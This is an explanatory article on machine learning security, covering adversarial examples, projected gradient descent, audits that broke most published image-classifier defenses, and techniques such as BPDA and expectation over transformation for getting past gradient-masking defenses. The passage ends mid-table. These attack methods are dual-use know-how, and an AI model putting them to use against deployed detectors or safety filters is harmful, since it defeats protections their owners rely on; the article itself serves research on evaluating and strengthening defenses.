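# Joint papers by attackers and defenders in machine learning security

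## What do attackers and defenders in machine learning security do?

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who specializes in attacks on machine learning, wrote *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020) with Hany Farid, an image-forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley. They tested programs that detect computer-generated photographs and found that changes too slight for a viewer to notice could make the programs classify a fake picture as real. Joint papers like this are uncommon between people who build protections for machine learning systems and people who break them.

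A machine learning model learns its task from examples, such as labeled photographs, rather than from rules a programmer writes. Developers usually test it on new, similar examples, but a good score is little evidence of how it will handle inputs designed to make it fail. Machine learning security deals with such inputs, among other threats. An attack is a method that makes a machine learning system fail in a way its owner wants to prevent, for instance by getting a malicious program past a virus scanner. A defense is a method for stopping a class of attacks.

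The obvious reason to study attacks is to protect systems from criminals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, gives reliability as another reason. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about one chance in a thousand of finding the failure. Someone who searches for it deliberately may do much better.

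### Threat models and access

A claim of security needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, someone attacking a virus scanner wants it to label a malicious program harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error. The attacker can change the program in any way that keeps it working, and may or may not have a copy of the scanner to practice on. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one either no experiment could refute the claim or almost any experiment could. Attackers must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defense's designers promise protection only against changes up to a certain size, a researcher who succeeds with a larger change has learned something useful but has not broken the defense.

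Researchers classify attackers by how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), and can calculate how any small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defenses for language models, further distinguishes black-box attackers who receive a score for every possible answer from those who receive only the final answer. Scores help a good deal because they show whether a failed attempt came closer than the last one.

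Black-box attackers, who can't see inside the target model, can train their own model on the same task, attack it with full access, and try the resulting inputs on the target. Goodfellow and Papernot report in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that the target very often makes the same mistakes. Carlini and Farid attribute this to different models learning similar boundaries between categories when they are trained on the same task.

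### Adversarial examples

Most of the early work on defenses concerns one kind of attack. Write *x* for an ordinary input, say a photograph of a cat, *y* for its correct label, and *f* for the model. An adversarial example is an input *x′* that satisfies two conditions:

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x') \ne y$$

*D* measures the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is a small number that the threat model sets. The definition assumes that a small enough change to an input doesn't change its correct label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after the change, so any other label is an error. In a targeted attack, the second condition becomes *f*(*x′*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

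For images, a common choice of *D* is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the ℓ∞ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each value can change by at most the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

Some researchers think this definition is convenient but too narrow. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader one that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake. They argue that few real attackers need invisible changes. For example, a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past software that compares the stream with the original, but the viewers want the streamer to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border.

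Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model fits real threats poorly. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones. That seems right, but a system that passes the small-change test may still fail against an attacker with looser limits, such as the boxing pirate.

The difficulty is greater with language models because a paragraph of text has no obvious ε. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined than the image problem and harder to solve and evaluate.

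### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search for *x′* is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued for using it as the benchmark attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). A PGD attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The model's parameters stay fixed during the attack, unlike in training, which adjusts them to lower the loss.

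The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within the allowed range. For every pixel, the attacker computes whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would increase the loss, and moves the pixel a small step in that direction. Any pixel that has now strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the range. Then the attacker repeats the whole procedure from the new image. In symbols, each round is

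$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- *x* is the original input, *xᵗ* is the altered input after *t* rounds, and *xᵗ⁺¹* is the next version.
- *L* is the loss, which depends on the model's parameters θ, the current input and the correct label *y*.
- ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel value that gives how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
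- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so that every value moves by the same amount, up or down.
- α is the size of the step.
- 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the projection, which returns anything outside the allowed range around *x* to the nearest point inside it.

Take a pixel with the value 0.50, with ε at 0.03 and α at 0.01. If a higher value raises the loss in every round, the pixel goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The fourth step would bring it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. Thousands of other pixels move at the same time, some of them downward, and together these tiny shifts can change the label. (The method climbs, despite its name. Raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

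The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones, and it misses much that PGD finds. To test how much PGD itself might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated inputs with higher loss might exist where such attacks rarely reach. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses.

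Its success also made the field unusual. Nasr and colleagues observe that in most computer security, people devise the best attacks and use software to help. Against image classifiers, however, a simple algorithm that needed little computation found adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could.

The same mathematics describes a defense. Mądry and colleagues wrote the two roles into one expression:

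$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data (𝔼 denotes the average). In practice, the defender runs PGD on the training images and trains the model to label the altered versions correctly, which is called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, the resulting model classified 46% of images correctly under a strong white-box attack. On MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was above 89%.

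### One success against a claim about every input

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is under attack. Researchers can measure it only with the attacks they have thought to run, so percentages like these are upper bounds. A better attack can show that the true figure is lower.

An attacker claims that a bad input exists and proves it by producing one, which anyone can then feed to the model. A defender claims that the allowed range contains no such input, or very few. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, and even if each can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Confidence in a defense comes from serious attempts to break it that fail, above all adaptive attacks,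 which are designed against that particular defense with knowledge of how it works.

Defenders can sometimes prove that a model resists attacks instead of searching for attacks that break it. Randomized smoothing, which adds heavy random noise to every pixel, comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter the model's answer. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and most defenses have no guarantee at all. Goodfellow and Papernot attribute this to a lack of theory, since finding an adversarial example means solving an optimization problem whose solutions mathematicians have few tools to describe. In cryptography, they write, the defender seems to have the advantage under reasonable assumptions, and they leave open whether this could ever be true in machine learning.

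The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if attackers must commit first, defenders can collect samples of the attack and train a model to recognize them. A researcher who publishes a defense usually gives up the advantage of moving last. Carlini and Farid describe both situations for fake images. A forger can keep adjusting a picture until it passes a social network's detector, whereas a fact-checker who checks old news photographs moves last.

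### Kerckhoffs's principle and Schneier's remark

Defenders usually decide how much to assume an attacker knows by following a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The system included the tables, code books and machines, but not the key. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people in an army would carry these things, and any of them might lose his copy in battle.

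*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version of the principle, in which security rests on the choice of keys alone and designers treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened it to "the enemy knows the system." Designers only have to work as though the design were public, as Petitcolas notes elsewhere; they don't have to publish it.

In machine learning, the principle favors white-box tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes these as the most common setting in robustness research, because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure a defense most accurately. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner wrote that even when the attacker has less access, they should at least know the model's architecture and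 training method and be able to query it. In a talk on the same work, Athalye and colleagues said that a threat model must assume the attacker has read the defender's paper.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

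Besides what attackers know, which Kerckhoffs's principle addresses, it matters who they are. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, writes, "Anyone can design a cipher that he himself cannot break." The observation is much older. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 on how many people with a slight knowledge of codes felt sure they could construct an unbreakable one. People fail to break their own cipher, Schneier explains, and take this as evidence that nobody can. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a supposedly uncrackable scheme in college and later found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

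A machine learning researcher who tests their own defense alone is likely to miss whatever they overlooked while building it. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to switch their frame of mind completely once the defense is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it does not work. Athalye and colleagues advise learning to break defenses before building any. Both are good advice, but they still leave the designer, who has the most to lose, to judge the defense. Another remedy is to have somebody else test it.

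### What counts as a joint paper

A joint paper has some authors who build or rely on a kind of defense and others who try to break it. Carlini and Farid's study is one. Carlini came from the attacking side, while Farid had helped build a detector that recognizes faked videos of politicians by their mannerisms, and his field relies on such tools. Neither had built the two published detectors they tested. Several researchers who had built them helped get them running, and Carlini and Farid thank them in the paper, but such help does not make a paper joint. The 2019 guidelines are also a joint paper, because their nine authors include Carlini and Athalye as well as Aleksander Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, who had developed adversarial training with PGD.

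A paper is not joint if a single team wrote both the attack and the defense. Mądry and colleagues wrote both in 2017, and nearly everyone who proposes a defense runs some attack on it. Schneier's remark applies to all of them, since the people who hope the defense will hold also choose the tests. Their results can still be sound. Mądry's team released their code and invited others to attack their models. Athalye and colleagues later reported that they could not break the CIFAR-10 defense, which is better evidence for it than the team's own tests.

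Audits by outsiders are another arrangement. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the published results of other people's defenses, attacked the defenses and showed the designers what they had found. The designers could respond, but they had no part in planning the tests or writing the conclusions. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did much the same with thirteen more defenses. They contacted every team before submitting the paper, and all but one, which never replied, acknowledged that the attacks worked. This paper is a less clear case because Mądry, who had designed a defense himself, is one of its authors. It still counts as an outside audit because no author had designed any of the thirteen defenses.

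## How often were published defenses broken, and how soon?

In four well-known audits published between 2016 and 2020, researchers tested 33 defenses against adversarial examples, nearly all for image classifiers. They broke 31, a few only in part. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on attacked images.

| Year | Tested | Broken | Time to break | How the auditors chose the sample |
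|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | About 8 months after the paper appeared online | One prominent defense |
| 2017 | 10 | 10, one of them only in part | About 1 to 9 months after the papers appeared online | Every method in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples |
| 2018 | 9 | 7, one of them only in part | 3 days after acceptance, 97 days after the submission deadline | Every defense at one conference that claimed white-box security without a proof |
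| 2020 | 13 | 13, three of them only in part | From 2 months before the conference to 14 months after it | Picked by hand for variety from three conferences |

A defense is called "broken" here if an attack within its designers' threat model did far better than they had reported. A broken defense may have no effect or keep much of it, and the four audits didn't measure this in the same way.

### Defensive distillation

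The first of these defenses came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the last step of a classifier, called the softmax, which turns the network's score *z* for each class into a probability:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities (say, 80% a seven and 20% a one). The defender then trains a second network on these labels at the same temperature, and sets *T* back to 1 when the network is put into use.

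Papernot and colleagues expected this to make the model smoother, so that its output would change less when a pixel changed. Their measurements seemed to confirm it. The success rate of the attack they used fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST's handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10's small photographs. The gradients that attackers follow shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a more mundane explanation for the small gradients. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, which cancels the division. In their copy of the defense, the average size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once *T* is back at 1, these huge scores push every probability so close to 0 or 1 that a small change to the image hardly changes it.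 Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again, made two smaller changes to the old attack, and made the network output the wrong digit they had chosen on 96.4% of images by altering 4.7% of the pixels. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They thought this comparison was not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

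In the same month, two of the designers, Papernot and McDaniel, published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), which tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method, an existing one-step attack. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 88% to under 1.5%. The defense had now stopped a second old attack, but it still did not protect against an attacker who knew to divide by 100, and the paper did not discuss that new attack. In August, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

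### Ten ways to detect an attack

Since classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten methods in the first seven papers on the idea. They tested them against attackers who didn't know a detector was there, attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector, and attackers who knew everything.

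Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their designers believed, even against attackers who knew nothing about them. One detector that examines the network's inner layers caught 99% of images made with older attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and raised a false alarm on 28% of ordinary images.

Attackers with full knowledge of the defenses got past all ten detection methods. Carlini and Wagner measured how much more they had to alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector than to fool the classifier alone. One method, which trains the network to put attacked digits in a separate class, caught 98.5% of images from an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and Wagner judged that five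 of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Testing on MNIST, a simple dataset, misled people. One detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and attacked digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such empty border.

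The best of the ten methods runs each image through the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Getting past it on CIFAR-10 required changing the images about five times as much. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only method they had not completely broken, although the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

### The ICLR 2018 papers

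The next audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, covered a single conference, the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to a talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the conference accepted thirteen papers on defenses. The auditors left out those that offered a mathematical proof or claimed only black-box security, and tested the other nine. (An early version of the audit covered eight, which is why some accounts give the result as seven out of eight.)

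| Defense | What it does | Images | Accuracy the designers reported under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie unusually far from their neighbors inside the network | CIFAR-10 | Their own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 1% or less |
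| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one an image generator can make | MNIST | Over 95% for the best version | 55% |
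| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | About the same as in the audit | 15% |

Most of these tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit for cascade adversarial training was half that, so its 15% is a much weaker result than the 47% above it. ImageNet has larger images in many more categories than MNIST and is much harder to defend, so comparisons between collections mean little.

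Two of the rows need explanation. The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality told the auditors that they had meant it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. But they had tried to evade it and failed, which made it look like a defense. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. The auditors could reduce its accuracy to zero in theory, by assuming that the program always finds the generator's best match for an image. The real program is less exact, which happened to make the attack fail. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

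### The thirteen defenses of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether defenses had improved since designers began testing them more carefully. They took thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writes that in all but three of the papers the designers had tried to attack their own defense, and that he had expected to find that defenses had clearly improved.

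Ten of the thirteen turned out to give little or no protection:

- A group of networks trained to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48% and ended at 0%. Most of the fall came from giving the attack larger steps and more of them.
- A statistical test that had caught 71% of attacks caught none.
- A method for filtering images was supposed to keep accuracy above 75% when an attacker changed 55 pixels of a digit. The auditors needed about 15, the same as with no defense.
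- The only defense for speech recognition raised the necessary change to the sound from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 steps.

The other three defenses kept some of their accuracy. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 35% to 15%. A set of adversarially trained detectors fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. The last defense, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 44%. But adversarial training alone gives its underlying model 42.5%, so the blending added almost nothing.

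### How fast is fast?

On 1 February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which broke seven defenses that ICLR had accepted three days earlier. ICLR's page for the *6th International Conference on Learning Representations* gives 27 October 2017 as the submission deadline, 29 January 2018 for decisions and 30 April for the start of the conference. The paper therefore appeared 88 days before the designers could present their defenses there. The work took longer than three days, however. ICLR's submissions were public during review, so the auditors could have started up to 97 days before posting the paper.

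Of the thirteen defenses attacked in 2020, five were due to appear at ICLR that spring, about two months later, and the oldest dated from NeurIPS in December 2018. The longer intervals for the older defenses don't mean they were harder to break. Carlini writes that he and his three co-authors spent two months on all thirteen, and another team had already broken one of them with a very similar attack, published in July 2019.

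So the times in the table mostly depend on when someone tried to break each defense, but also on practical matters such as whether the designers released their code. In 2017 the auditors had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from the published descriptions, whereas in 2020 they could get the code for every defense. The intervals would be longer still if they were measured to the attack's formal publication. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that a security conference rejected that August 2016 paper because it had "no real insights". It came out at a different conference in 2017, most of a year after distillation was broken.

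### What 31 out of 33 can and can't tell us

The 2018 audit comes closest to giving a failure rate for published defenses, because the auditors tested every defense that met a stated condition. They broke seven of nine, or seven of thirteen if the untested papers are included, but these figures cover only one conference in one year. The 2017 sample was also complete in a sense, but it contained only the earliest detectors. The 94% figure is not a failure rate for all published defenses.

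The 2020 sample is harder to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues required that a defense had passed review at one of the three conferences and that it clearly illustrated some idea. They state that they reported every defense they first selected. I see no reason to doubt this, and it means they didn't drop the defenses they couldn't break. But the first selection may still not have been neutral. When they believed that two defenses would fail in the same situations, they kept only one, so they had some idea of how defenses might fail before they chose. However, they included the adversarially trained detectors even though they initially expected them to withstand attack.

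The sample is also small. According to Carlini, researchers submitted between fifty and a hundred defenses to each of the most recent conferences. If one published defense in five could withstand these auditors, a random sample of thirteen would still contain only breakable defenses about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). So even if the thirteen had been chosen at random, breaking all of them would be just about compatible with a 20% survival rate.

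The audits refuted the designers' accuracy figures, but they didn't show that the techniques were useless. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to push every accuracy to zero, and they allow that some version of these techniques may make models more robust. When they removed ME-Net's image processing and attacked the network alone, they were surprised that they still couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, since an ordinary network would have dropped to about zero. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made it somewhat more robust.

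All 22 defenses in the 2018 and 2020 audits had passed peer review at leading conferences, where reviewers had accepted claims of 50% or 60% accuracy when the true figure was close to zero. In those years, if only a new defense's designers had tested it, readers had good reason to expect its accuracy to fall once others attacked it.

### Why adversarial training survived

Most of the broken defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Adversarial training leaves the gradient intact, and the defender uses it to run projected gradient descent (PGD) during training. An attacker who later uses PGD is looking for the same kind of change to the input that the model has already trained on. Athalye and colleagues applied their checks for hidden gradients to the designers' evaluation, and it passed all of them.

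The claim by Mądry and colleagues held up partly because it was modest. The audit's figure almost matched the one they had reported, but the defense was only partial, since the model still got more than half of the attacked images wrong.

The failures of some combined defenses support this explanation. Several designers added adversarial training to their own method and reported higher accuracy than either gave alone. The auditors reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. In 2020 a network with a deliberately jagged response to its input fell from 50% to 0.16% despite adversarial training. ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, and Tramèr and colleagues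 explain that the added component had weakened it, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks.

Athalye and colleagues noted two further limits. Other researchers had found the method hard to apply to a dataset as large as ImageNet. And a model trained only against changes that are limited in how much they alter any one pixel gains little protection against changes measured in other ways, such as by total size. These remarks and the 47% figure date from 2018. The figure is for one model on one set of small photographs, so it does not indicate the accuracy of models trained since.

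## What is an adaptive attack, and how did it become the expected test?

An adaptive attack targets the way one particular defense works. A static test runs a fixed set of attacks chosen before the defense existed or without regard to it. Static tests take little effort and make defenses easy to compare, but a defense can pass one by blocking only the particular attacks in the set. Most of the defenses broken in the 2018 audit had done this by disrupting the gradient that the attacks followed, and the auditors found ways to recover it.

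### Three ways to hide a gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires the gradient of the loss, which shows whether slightly raising each pixel's value would raise the loss. A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design hides this information without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of obfuscated gradients and a way to attack each.

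Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. In thermometer encoding, for instance, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its row of ones and zeros. Other defenses shatter the gradient by accident, through numerical errors. Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network to get an answer, and the backward pass works back from the answer to the pixels. To get around shattered gradients, the attacker leaves the forward pass alone and, in the backward pass, replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth approximation. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

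Many defenses clean up the image with some function *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*. The cleaned image should look much like the original, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. At a particular image *x̂* this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

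The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to change the original. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When the auditors used the stand-in on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and worked far less well against thermometer encoding.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense. If a defense resizes each image at random, the gradient is different every time, and a change that helps at one size may hurt at another. The attacker therefore averages over the defense's random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

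$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here *t* is one random transformation, *T* is the distribution the defense draws it from, and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the attacker's own draws from *T*. The equality means that the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate by sampling. The attacker has to know the distribution but not which transformation the defense will pick next.

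Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds the output of one computation into the next many times over, for example in a loop that repairs the image before classifying it. Working backward through the loop multiplies many numbers together, and the product shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker avoids the loop with a change of variables. Instead of searching over images *x*, the attacker searches over some other quantity *z* and sets *x* = *h*(*z*), where *h* is smooth and produces only images that the loop *g* leaves alone:

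$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{so that} \quad f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

Defense-GAN uses an image generator to remove adversarial changes from pictures. An attacker can search over the generator's inputs for one that produces a misclassified picture. Because the generator can already make that picture, the defense should in principle leave it unchanged.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose that an image has two pixels and a defense rounds each to the nearest 0.1. Write *a* and *b* for the rounded values. The defense predicts class 1 if the score

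$$s = 4a - 4b - 0.2$$

is positive, and class 0 otherwise. The image is (0.56, 0.44), which rounds to (0.6, 0.4). The score is 2.4 − 1.6 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the prediction is class 1. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.05.

Ordinary PGD fails when it starts from the image itself. If the first pixel rises from 0.56 to 0.561, it still rounds to 0.6 and the score stays the same. The gradient is zero for both pixels, so the attack never changes the image, and a designer who ran only this attack would record the image as safe.

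An attacker who treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass gets a gradient of (4, −4). To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first pixel and increases the second. Moving each by the full 0.05 gives (0.51, 0.49). The real defense rounds both values to 0.5, so the score becomes 2 − 2 − 0.2 = −0.2 and the prediction flips to class 0.

The example also shows why the forward pass should stay exact. After two steps of 0.01, the attacker is at (0.54, 0.46). Both pixels round to 0.5 there, so the attack has succeeded. Someone who had deleted the rounding altogether would compute a score of 2.16 − 1.84 − 0.2 = 0.12 and conclude that the image was still in class 1.

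Even random guessing works better here than ordinary PGD. The prediction flips whenever the first pixel is below 0.55 and the second is above 0.45. Each condition holds over 40% of that pixel's allowed range, so 16% of randomly chosen points succeed. If random search finds adversarial examples but a search with full access to the model doesn't, there is probably something wrong with the gradient.

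### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list this as one of four warning signs, and every defense they knew of that masked its gradients had at least one of them:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps. The longer attack should do better, so it is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more.
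- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply swap the cat for a picture of a dog.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

A paper's own results sometimes show these signs. In the 2020 audit, Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the designers of one classifier had allowed unreasonably large changes to its inputs and still had not reduced its accuracy to zero. But they found no clear warning signs in the paper on the statistical test that later caught none of their attacks, partly because that paper reported little besides detection rates.

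### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected advice of this kind in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The first part sets out principles, and the rest is a checklist with reasons for each item.

The main principle is that designers should state a threat model, ask what attack could possibly defeat their defense, and then show that every plausible candidate fails. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, even if they are the best available, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses. The guidelines are especially firm that a defense's success against attackers who don't know it is there is a bare minimum and is no evidence that it can withstand stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in their 2017 audit to show that some detectors failed even against them. In the guidelines, they regret not making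 this purpose explicit and discourage others from citing the audit to support such tests.

The checklist has three levels. The first covers flaws that can invalidate a result completely:

- The threat model is vague, or assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the defense works.
- No adaptive attack has access to the whole defense from input to output.
- The designers don't release their code and trained models. (The auditors of 2018 had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.)
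- The paper doesn't report accuracy on ordinary images, which a defense may reduce.
- The attacks fail basic checks. A larger permitted change should always raise the success rate, for example, and very large changes should push accuracy down to the level of random guessing.

The second level is about choosing and running attacks. Designers should try several different kinds, because a second attack that is nearly identical to the first adds little. At least one should not use gradients, and at least one should use only the model's final answer. Designers should also attack a similar model and test whether the resulting inputs fool their own model. They should double the number of steps to check that the attack has stopped improving. They shouldn't rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, because its inventors never meant it as a strong test. Testing only with the attack used in training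 is also dangerous.

The third level contains checks that help in fewer cases, such as removing parts of the defense one at a time or trying a new attack on a model that the designers have broken on purpose. Another check is to take the worst result for each image across all attacks before averaging. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first half of the test images and another on the second half. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, so a paper that reports the lower of the two figures will give 50%, but an attacker who tries both attacks on every image reduces accuracy to 0%.

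The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and point out that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew of, does not.

### From near zero to nearly all

Adaptive testing spread quickly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers had adaptively tested almost none of their defenses in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from three audits whose auditors chose defenses in different ways, so they only roughly measure the whole field, but the change is too large for the choice of samples to explain all of it. Yet the 2020 auditors still wholly or partly broke all thirteen defenses they examined.

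Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this about the guidelines. Tramèr and colleagues write that community efforts and guidelines had a noticeably positive effect. But in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) say that people mostly neglected the guidelines because they were hard to apply. They cite the same thirteen defenses as evidence and describe them as published after the guidelines, though the oldest, from 2018, predates them. The two views can be reconciled, since most designers did run something they called an adaptive attack, but often it wasn't adapted to their own defense.

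Many had taken an attack that broke some earlier defense and reused it without asking what the new defense required. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attackers were partly to blame, because their papers usually presented only the final, successful attack, with nothing about how they had found it or what they had tried before. The 2020 paper therefore goes through each of the thirteen cases from the first reading onward, failed ideas included. The auditors needed no new techniques for any of them. They draw out seven recurring themes:

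| Theme | A case from the thirteen defenses |
|---|---|
| Keep the attack simple | The designers of one detector combined four goals in one loss; the auditors replaced this with a simple search along a line between two images |
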